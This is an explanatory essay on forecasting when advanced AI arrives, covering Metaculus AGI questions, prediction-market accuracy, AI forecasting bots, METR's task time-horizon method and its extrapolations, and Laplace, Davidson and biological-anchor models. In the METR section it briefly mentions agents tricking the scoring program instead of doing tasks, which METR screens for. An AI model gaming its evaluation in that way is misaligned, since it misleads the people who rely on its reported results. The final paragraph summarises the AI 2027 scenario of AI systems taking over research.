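Metaculus, a forecasting website founded in 2015, uses points instead of money. Users state a probability, change it whenever they like, and earn points for accuracy once the question resolves. The site calculates a median of users' latest forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. Suppose five users say 20%, 30%, 40%, 70% and 80%. The ordinary median is 40%. If the 70% and 80% forecasts are the newest and each counts three times as much as each of the others, the weighted median is 70%. For a question about a date, each user draws a probability curve over possible dates, and the site combines the curves in a similar way.

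On a prediction market such as Kalshi or Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up, and anyone who thinks it is lower can bet against the event. Manifold works similarly with play money.

Economists often prefer prediction markets to polls on little evidence. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes experiments that randomly assigned forecasters to markets or to polls in which they could keep updating their probabilities. The best polls, with forecasts combined by the best formulas, were often at least as accurate as the markets. In *Scientific American*'s "How prediction markets could forecast the future of science" (2026), the finance researcher Richard Borghesi says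 that markets on scientific questions are less informative when traders lack specialist knowledge.

### The AGI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* calls the site's question about when AGI will arrive one of its most cited. The question has two well-known versions, one for "weakly general" AI and one for the first general AI system. Each requires a single system to meet four conditions.

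| Area | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Knowledge and language | 90% on a test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to | 90% on average in the exam questions of MMLU, and at least 75% in every subject |
| Mathematics or programming | Beat 75% of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, having trained on fewer than ten such exams | 90% on interview-level programming problems, at the first attempt |
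| Action | Explore all 24 rooms in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, with a suitable robot body |

None of the eight conditions tests autonomous planning very well. The game tests it best, because the player has to find keys and carry them through many rooms before they are useful. Building the car also takes many steps, but the instructions supply most of them.

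In 2020 the median forecast for general AI was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 it had moved up to about 2031. This shift is far larger than in any of the researcher surveys, and most of it happened before AI agents were very useful. It is hard to interpret because thousands of people join and leave the site, so a change in the median may be due as much to new forecasters as to people changing their minds.

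The wording makes the date later than many readers assume. A system has to meet all four conditions, so the chance that it does so by a given year can't be higher than the chance that it meets the hardest one. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that AI will meet the three conditions about conversation, knowledge and programming by 2031, but gives the model car only a 50% chance. Her chance for general AI by 2031 is then at most 50%, and about 48% if the two are independent. Her median date depends mostly on when she expects a robot to be able to build the model car. Researchers' forecasts for folding laundry turned out badly, so this condition could delay the question's resolution for years after software can plan and run an office project alone.

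The weaker question allows only about ten SAT papers in a model's training data. Developers now train language models on much of the public internet, which contains far more than that. A model could therefore get every answer right and still fail the condition, unless the people judging the question read it loosely. The Loebner Prize has also stopped running, so somebody would have to organise a similar test.

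Market contracts often use a simpler criterion, such as whether OpenAI will announce by a given date that it has achieved AGI. An announcement is easy to verify, but it depends on what the company's lawyers and investors want as well as on what its systems can do.

### Prices for events decades away

Traders correct wrong market prices because they can make money by doing so, but there is much less money to make on distant events. For example, a contract might pay $1 at the end of 2050 if AGI has arrived by then, and trade at 60 cents. A trader who is 90% sure of AGI expects to get back 90 cents, which over 24 years is a return of 1.7% a year. Another trader, who thinks the chance is only 10%, can bet against AGI for 40 cents and also expects 90 cents back, a return of about 3.4% a year. If a savings account pays 4% a year, both would expect to earn more by saving.

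Both would do better with the savings account, so neither trades, and the price stays at 60 cents even though one believes the probability is 90% and the other 10%. If the contract paid out in a year, they would expect returns of 50% and 125%, and both would want to trade. An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money it holds, but traders would still have to trust that the exchange will exist in 2050.

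Traders don't have to wait for the market to resolve, since they can sell to someone else. But then they are betting on what other people will think of AGI in a year or two, and they can profit from a popular opinion even if it is wrong.

Metaculus uses points instead of money, so forecasting a distant event doesn't tie up funds that could earn interest. But feedback on such forecasts is still slow. A user who forecasts elections can check her method every few months, while one who forecasts AGI for 2045 has to wait until AGI arrives or 2045 passes without it. Until then, the site can't give her forecast less weight for being bad.

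### A million settled forecasts

The largest test of these platforms appeared in 2026 in the journal *PNAS*. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University collected 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and twelve subject areas. The abstract of their preprint, *The knowability of the future*, reports that events given a probability of p happened about p of the time. The abstract of the published paper, which Tabarrok quotes in full in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), adds that closer analysis found systematic over- and underestimation in "highly consequential areas".

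NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news article on the paper, reports that the platforms put the chances too high for events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events in elections. It also reports that forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. They became more accurate after that mainly because participants got better at telling which events would happen.

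Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that calibration is the wrong standard, since a forecaster can sometimes pass by always saying 50%. He prefers the Brier score, which splits into three parts when one groups the forecasts by their stated probability:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

Here nₖ is the number of forecasts in group k, pₖ is their stated probability, oₖ is the share of those events that happened, and o is the share of all events that happened. The first term is the calibration error. The second term lowers the score and measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The third term depends only on the questions.

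Suppose 50 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance has no calibration error and no separation, and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A second forecaster gives an 80% chance to 50 of the events, of which 40 happen, and a 20% chance to the other 50, of which 10 happen. She is just as well calibrated, but her separation is 0.09, which lowers her score to 0.16.

The markets also pass this stricter test. Decker found that they consistently beat all other available forecasts except sports betting odds. He also tested whether extra money makes markets more accurate. Traders who win a bet tend to put their winnings into the kinds of market they already know, and these windfalls did not improve the markets' accuracy in the short run. A large sum staked on an AGI contract is therefore only a weak reason to believe its price.

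Platforms overestimate the chances of technological events on average, but the panels' forecasts of AI progress were nearly all too low. These findings can both be true because the platforms' "technology" category includes many questions about whether a company will launch a product by a given date, and companies are often late. AI benchmarks may be an exception within the category, in which case lowering the platforms' probabilities for AI milestones to correct for the average bias would make the forecasts worse.

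Smaller studies also find biases that depend on the subject and the time left before a question resolves. Le (2026) analysed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices in political markets were persistently too close to 50%. *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?* finds that the Metaculus community overestimates the probability of events it considers nearly impossible and underestimates the probability of those it considers nearly certain.

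None of this evidence shows whether forecasts of a date in the 2040s are reliable. The million forecasts all come from questions that have settled, and ten years of data can't include a question that stayed open for twenty. Adding long-term questions that settled early would bias the sample towards yes answers because, as with the panel's forecasts for 2030, a question on AGI by 2050 can settle early only if the answer is yes.

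### AI systems as forecasters

During 2026, a growing share of the best forecasters on these sites were AI systems. An AI forecaster is usually a language model inside software that looks up news and data, produces several estimates and combines them. It is an AI agent with a modest goal that does its research without guidance.

Metaculus runs tournaments for such bots in a project called FutureEval, and has its hand-picked "Pro Forecasters" answer some of the same questions. In the tournament that ran from January to April 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions that settled by May. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (BenWilson, 2026), Metaculus' report on the results, states that the professionals scored higher, but that the scores were close and any differences could be noise. This does not show that the two are equal, since a small but real human lead would look the same.

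The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July about a different test, which takes half of its questions from prediction platforms and generates the other half from databases of things like prices and conflict deaths. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that a month later, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, including first. He works with a company that makes one of these systems, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

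Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that answering some of the questions from prediction platforms, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, is close to looking up a number. It also says the AI may be copying the market. ForecastBench shows the AI the market's price from ten days earlier, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The objection applies less to the Metaculus results, where the bots competed with people on the same questions.

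AI forecasters have roughly caught up with skilled people on questions that settle within a few months. A machine that copies a good market price will do well on many of those questions, but on AGI it would be copying a price that nobody has much reason to correct. Developers also can't test an AI on old long-range questions in the usual way, because a current model was trained on text describing what happened. Asking it in 2026 to forecast 2016 from the standpoint of 1996 would test its memory rather than its forecasting.

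Long-range forecasts also depend heavily on conditions, such as whether companies keep increasing their spending on computing power. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a civilisation-building strategy game. Researchers can replay a game from the same point with one thing changed and see the effect.

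AI forecasters have made the same mistakes as human forecasters about AI progress. In the summer of 2026, by Alexander's account, the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI's system solved Navier–Stokes in September. Some experts told Alexander that there may be no special problem with forecasting AI, and events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But this forecast, like nearly all the other misses, underestimated AI progress, and it covered only the few months left in the year.

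## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasters can also estimate a date by plotting what AI systems could do at several points in time, fitting a line, and reading off when it reaches the level they care about. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of this kind.

People forecasting autonomous planning most often extrapolate METR's time horizon. Each test is a small example of such planning, but the tests cover a narrow range of goals. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score every result.

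### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR begins by timing professionals, whom it hires with about five years of experience on average. It gives them the same instructions as the AI agent and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

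METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. It multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root. If one engineer takes two hours and another takes eight, the task's length is four hours, whereas the ordinary average is five.

The agent then attempts each task several times, currently six, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a scale, the agent has to reach a human standard to succeed. On the eight-hour machine-learning tasks, for example, it has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR also looks for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

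Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and METR picks the h and b that best fit the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by e^(−b), or about 0.55 if b is 0.6.

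Take an agent with h = 16 hours and b = 0.6. It has a 31% chance of completing a 40-hour task. To find its 80% horizon, set P to 0.8. Then b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.386, which gives

t = h / 2^(1.386/b)

With b = 0.6, the divisor is about 5, so the 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours.

Real agents are similar. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, 5.5 times its 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*. Kwa and colleagues found ratios between four and six for the models they tested.

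On the same curve, the example agent's 99% horizon is less than five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could change the estimate.

According to the page, agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

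### What a 50% chance means

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler account, in which an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success would then be P = 2^(−t/h), where t is the length of the task and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours, a ratio of about three. The measured ratios are larger, most likely because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, so agents fail at some short ones too.

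METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

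So if an agent has a 50% chance of success on week-long tasks, retrying the ones it fails often won't help. But a user who learns which jobs the agent can do may be able to rely on it for those, even when they are much longer than its 80% horizon.

### The trend since 2019

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds. OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in April 2025. When Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date, the points lay close to a straight line, so the horizon grew by a roughly constant factor each year. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days).

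To find out what had improved, they read a sample of failed runs, 31 by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 had repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 in only two. Poor planning or a poor choice of tools accounted for four of GPT-4's failures and six of o1's, but o1's failures came on harder tasks, so this doesn't show that it planned worse. The drop in repeated actions suggests that horizons grew largely because agents got better at recovering from mistakes.

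METR changed its task set in January 2026. The new set, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take people eight hours or more. On the new set, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (with an interval from 107 to 161 days), compared with every 165 days on the old set over the same period.

Some of that difference comes from changes in the tasks rather than in AI. With the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. These shifts made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

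But progress had also sped up on the old tasks. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days over the longer run. Epoch AI also found an acceleration on three measures of AI capability, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

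The following horizons are at 50% success. The first five come from METR's January revision and the last from February.

| AI model | Released | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
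| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

When METR added the Mythos preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Mythos's time horizon at 80% success was 3.1 hours. If its 50% horizon is about five times as long, as is usual, it is already near that limit.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) made the next revision on November 20, 2026, adding much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Its source for both claims is the news site The Information.

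A work week is a round figure, and probably a very uncertain one. METR needs many tasks longer than an agent's horizon and many shorter ones to estimate that horizon, and timing a task that takes several weeks is very expensive.

Growth from 12 hours in February to 40 in November would mean that the horizon doubled about every five months, rather than every 3.6. That is poor evidence of a slowdown, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks and the February one was very uncertain. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was seven hours, which is well within its interval, the growth fits a doubling time of 3.6 months.

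### From a work week to a work year

The projected wait until AI reaches a target horizon is the number of doublings between today's horizon and the target, multiplied by the doubling time. A work month of 167 hours is log₂(167/40), or about 2.1, doublings from a work week of 40 hours, and a work year of 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings from a work week. Kwa and colleagues chose a month as their target partly because new employees take about that long to start being useful.

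The table below counts from November 2026. It uses the latest doubling time, and also the original seven months in case growth returns to its old pace.

| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Work month, 50% success | 7 months (mid-2027) | 14 months (early 2028) |
| Work year, 50% success | 20 months (mid-2028) | 40 months (early 2030) |
| Work month, 80% success | 16 months (early 2028) | 31 months (mid-2029) |
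| Work year, 80% success | 29 months (spring 2029) | 56 months (mid-2031) |

The rows for 80% success start from eight hours, which is 40 hours divided by the factor of 5 from the worked example. Their dates are 2.3 doublings later than those for 50% success, a delay of 8 months at the faster pace and 16 months at the slower one. If the newest models' curves have the usual slope, AI is already at about the eight-hour level that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to reach in 2030.

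Errors in the starting point have a modest effect on these dates. If today's horizon is really 20 hours, every date is one doubling later. Even a tenfold error would shift the dates by only 3.3 doublings, or one year at the faster pace and two at the slower one. The pace matters more for distant targets, since a doubling time of 7 months rather than 3.6 makes the work-year date about 19 months later.

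Neither pace is guaranteed to last. Kwa and colleagues expected training for agent work and the eventual automation of AI research to speed up the trend, but thought that limits on the growth of computing power could slow it down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the automation of AI research is already having some effect.

The shape of the curve is also an assumption. On the data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR has seen no sign of slowing, so it has not used an S-shaped curve, which would eventually flatten. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to publish a particular ceiling, but it is not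 evidence that no ceiling exists.

It is also unclear what a horizon of a work year would measure. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people can't easily split up, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. As Cotra observed, few projects that take a person a year are single tasks in this sense. A colleague of hers proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need instead. By that measure, a 2,000-hour project that a team could finish in five weeks would count as a five-week task, and agents might manage it long before the dates in the table.

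The length of task an agent can complete also depends on how precisely a person states the goal. Cotra thought that agents already had horizons above 100 hours in March 2026 on a few extremely well-specified software jobs, such as writing a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). METR's tasks are less precisely specified, and most goals people would like to hand over are vaguer still.

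### How the projections of 2025 and early 2026 turned out

People began extending the trend as soon as METR published it, so some of their projections can be compared with later measurements. All the figures are for a 50% success rate except those from *AI 2027*, a scenario about very fast AI progress.

| Projection | Predicted horizon | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019, continued from o3 | 13 hours by November 2026 | About 40 hours |
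| Trend of 2024, continued from o3 | 31 hours by November 2026 | About 40 hours |
| Fast-progress case described by Greenblatt | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours; passed 8 hours around February 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, at 80% success | 4 hours by the end of 2025 | 1.5 hours in April 2026, 3.1 hours in May |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026, probably 15 to 40 | About 40 hours in November |
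| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |

The first two rows start from o3's 110 minutes and use doubling times published by Kwa and colleagues, 207 days for the whole period and 143 days for 2024 models. The forecast from the longer doubling time was too low by a factor of three. The forecast from the shorter one was close, although Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in that doubling time because it was based on so few models. Their main projection gave an 80% chance that the one-month horizon would arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At the current pace, it will arrive about a year before mid-2028.

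Projections that assumed progress would accelerate further were too fast. Greenblatt had found the arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 "reasonably compelling", but reported that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. In tdo's thread, a commenter called GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success strong evidence against the *AI 2027* projection, which required a model with a horizon eight times longer by the end of the year. No such model appeared in time, but by May 2026 Mythos had a horizon more than seven times GPT-5's original figure. Some of that gain came from the change of tasks.

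Cotra's January forecast has so far done better than the one that replaced it. If the outcome is a work week, or 40 hours, it is 0.7 doublings above her January forecast and 1.3 doublings below the 100 hours in her later one. The year has a few weeks left and a work week is an approximate figure, but she seems to have changed her forecast too much in response to a single impressive and very uncertain measurement.

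Extending the recent pace would therefore have given more accurate projections than extending the long-run average or assuming any further acceleration. In early 2025, however, nobody knew whether the faster growth would last. The record covers only about 20 months, and measurement errors could affect both the projections and the outcomes used to judge them.

### Guessed times and uneven steps

The measurement is weakest for the longest tasks, where the projections begin. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all 228 task lengths come from an expert's judgement because METR had no valid timing.

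ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated how much these gaps matter. METR treats each human time as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%. If all the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that half of people fail is harder than the times of those who succeed suggest.

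The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that makes all horizons too long by the same factor raises the line on a logarithmic graph without changing its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 would shift the projected dates by about four months at the fast pace or eight at the slow one.

If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

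Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from which AI systems could do it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. To test the curve, they divided the tasks into five groups, fitted it on four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Their curve predicted better than METR's formula on all twelve scores they used.

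The time a task takes a person is a good predictor of how hard it is for an AI, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where the curve is nearly flat and human time predicts almost nothing. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

This casts some doubt on the speed of progress in 2023 and 2024, when the leading models were crossing the flat stretch, but it does not explain the speed since then. Between o3 in April 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon rose from two hours to twelve, doubling about every four months, and all of that rise was above the flat stretch.

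Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also scored each AI system's ability directly, without converting it to human time, and the rescaled scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR may therefore have a good measure of general skill at these tasks, even where "time horizon" is a misleading name for it.

This result is more worrying for the future. The old tasks went up to about 30 hours, and there is no reason why the relationship between human time and difficulty should stay the same for longer tasks. If difficulty again rose little between a week and a month, horizons would jump with little real improvement, while a steep rise would make progress appear to stall.

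Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, whereas one more degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat. Claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall" therefore depend on the measure chosen. This is a fair objection to treating METR's time horizon as a measure of intelligence. It matters less to someone who wants to know when an agent could take over a month-long software project, provided the project resembles METR's tasks, because she cares about the length of the task itself.

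### Tidy tasks and untidy work

METR notes that real projects differ from its tasks, which are self-contained and have clear instructions and a definite test of success. Most jobs involve other people and produce results that a program cannot score. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job.

It also compares the horizon to what a new employee or freelancer could do, not someone who already knows the project. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers, and the agents' success rates fit the contractors' times better. If the same ratios apply to a 40-hour task, a maintainer could finish it in about two to eight hours.

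Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources are limited or the surroundings change while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But their success rose at a similar pace on more and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau. METR later found similar exponential trends in other subjects, starting from very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

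In some subjects, the time a task takes humans may not be a useful scale. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that this time was only weakly related to AI success on questions about videos, and another group's similar finding for a broad range of paid work. One can still fit the formula and calculate a horizon in such cases, but a longer horizon would be little help in predicting which tasks the AI could do.

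The November update added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticised claims of rapid AI progress, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

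Designing a useful test is close to the kind of planning people would most like to delegate. The goal is clear enough to state, but the agent has to judge for itself whether its idea is bad, because it gets no signal along the way. The same is true of much of organising a conference.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside AI companies contradicts the trend. He estimated that the best models of September 2026 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's measure, by converting their scores on an index of many benchmarks. He calculates that this is 133 times the 80% horizon on real research tasks at OpenAI and 177 times the one at Google, which would make those horizons about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

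Part of this gap comes from the conversion. A work week at 50% success implies about eight hours at 80%, so 26.7 hours is probably too high, and the ratio for OpenAI would be closer to 40.

Some of the remaining gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks that staff hand to an agent are impossible as stated, the agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, that alone would make its 80% horizon five times shorter. The gap left over would be about eightfold, which is large but believable given METR's findings on contractors and messy tasks.

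A constant gap would delay the forecast dates, but the trend would still be useful. Work 40 times harder than METR's tasks is 5.3 doublings behind, which is about a year and a half at the current pace or three years at the old one. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. If that continues, the gap will widen every month, and adding a fixed delay to METR's trend won't give a reliable forecast for ordinary work. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to establish this, and they conflict with METR's earlier finding that progress was as fast on messier tasks as on the rest.

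## Models that calculate an arrival date

Some forecasters build a model of what the arrival of advanced AI depends on, estimate a number for each part, and calculate a date. A trend line, by contrast, extends one measurement without explaining why it grows. The models range from the simplest, which has one input, to the most elaborate, which simulates AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors. In November 2026, the developers of this simulation used it to forecast a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027.

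### A prior from past failure

The one-input model uses only the number of years in which nobody has succeeded. If something has been tried n times and failed each time, and we know nothing else about it, a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(n + 2). AI research got its name in 1956, so by the end of 2026 it will have gone 70 years without producing AGI, meaning a machine that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of 1 in 72, or 1.4%, for 2027.

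To get the chance for the next ten years, multiply the chances of failing in each:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

That leaves 10/81, or about 12%, for success within ten years. The same calculation puts the median arrival date 71 years away, in 2097, and each further year without success moves that date two years later.

The rule's weakness is where it starts. Before any failures it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is more than even Herbert Simon expected. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replaced that starting assumption with one the forecaster has to choose. If p is the chance of success in the first year, the chance after n failures is

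1 / (1/p + n)

Setting p to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson looked at how often other ambitious research programmes had succeeded and thought a p of around 1/300 more reasonable. After 70 failures, that gives a probability of 1 in 370 for next year and 2.6% for the next ten years.

He also tried versions in which a "trial" is a fixed amount of research effort or computing power instead of a year, so a decade of fast growth contains more trials than a decade of slow growth. Combining these versions, he gave AGI about an 8% chance by 2036 and considered anything from 1% to 18% defensible.

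Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI had come, so his formula gives the same answer whatever the machines of the day can do. It therefore provides a starting estimate, made before looking at those machines. The formula also needs a clear line between failure and success. There is no such line for autonomous planning, which the General Problem Solver achieved in 1959 on a loose definition.

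### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, published a much larger model that used comparisons with the brain to estimate when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" AI, meaning one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a much higher bar than autonomous planning, though such an AI would presumably have to plan.

The model estimates how much computation the training would need and when anyone could pay for it. For the first estimate, Cotra used several biological comparisons. The smallest was the computation a brain does during a human childhood. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does 10²⁴ operations in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The largest was all the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems since the first ones evolved, which she put at around 10⁴¹ operations.

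Between these, Cotra placed estimates for training a neural network about as capable as a brain. They depended heavily on how long the AI must act before it learns whether it did well. An AI learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once. One learning to run month-long projects might get feedback only once a month, or about every 2.6 million seconds. Getting the same amount of feedback would then take 2.6 million times as much computation as if it came every second. This part of the model bore most directly on planning, and nobody knew which interval to use. Cotra gave each comparison a weight and combined them into one probability distribution over the computation needed.

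The second half is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose the training needs 10,000 times as much computation as anyone can afford today. Each year the price of computing falls by a fifth, so that a dollar buys 1.25 times as much. Companies double their spending, and better algorithms make each operation go 1.6 times as far. Together that is a fourfold gain a year (1.25 × 2 × 1.6), and the gap closes in

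log(10,000) / log(4) = 6.6 years

A ten-thousandfold gap would close in four years if the yearly gain were tenfold. A hundred-millionfold gap would take 13.3 years to close at fourfold growth a year. Because growth compounds, even an enormous error in the estimated requirement shifts the date by years or decades. But Cotra's comparisons span 17 powers of ten, and that range alone amounts to 28 years at fourfold growth.

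Her median was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040. She had come to think that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough, since it could help produce the rest, and that training on short tasks might go further than she had assumed.

The best-known objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who argued that biological quantities cannot be used to infer what an engineered mind needs, because evolution and engineers use computation differently and nobody knows how to convert between the two. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared computers with brains and predicted human-level machines by about 2010. Cotra's wide distribution partly answered this objection, because it allowed for very different conversion rates. But the result then depended on how she weighted those rates, which was a matter of judgement.

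Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power have real predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware, and they report that the central estimates from models built on these trends now fall in the 2030s. The models' estimates of how much computation is enough have no comparable support.

### The AI 2027 forecast

Cotra's rethinking in 2022 anticipated later models, which forecast when AI research will be automated. The most widely read of these models underlies *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes the years 2025 to 2027 month by month. In it, a company's AI systems take over first its programming and then its research, and progress accelerates until they become superintelligent.

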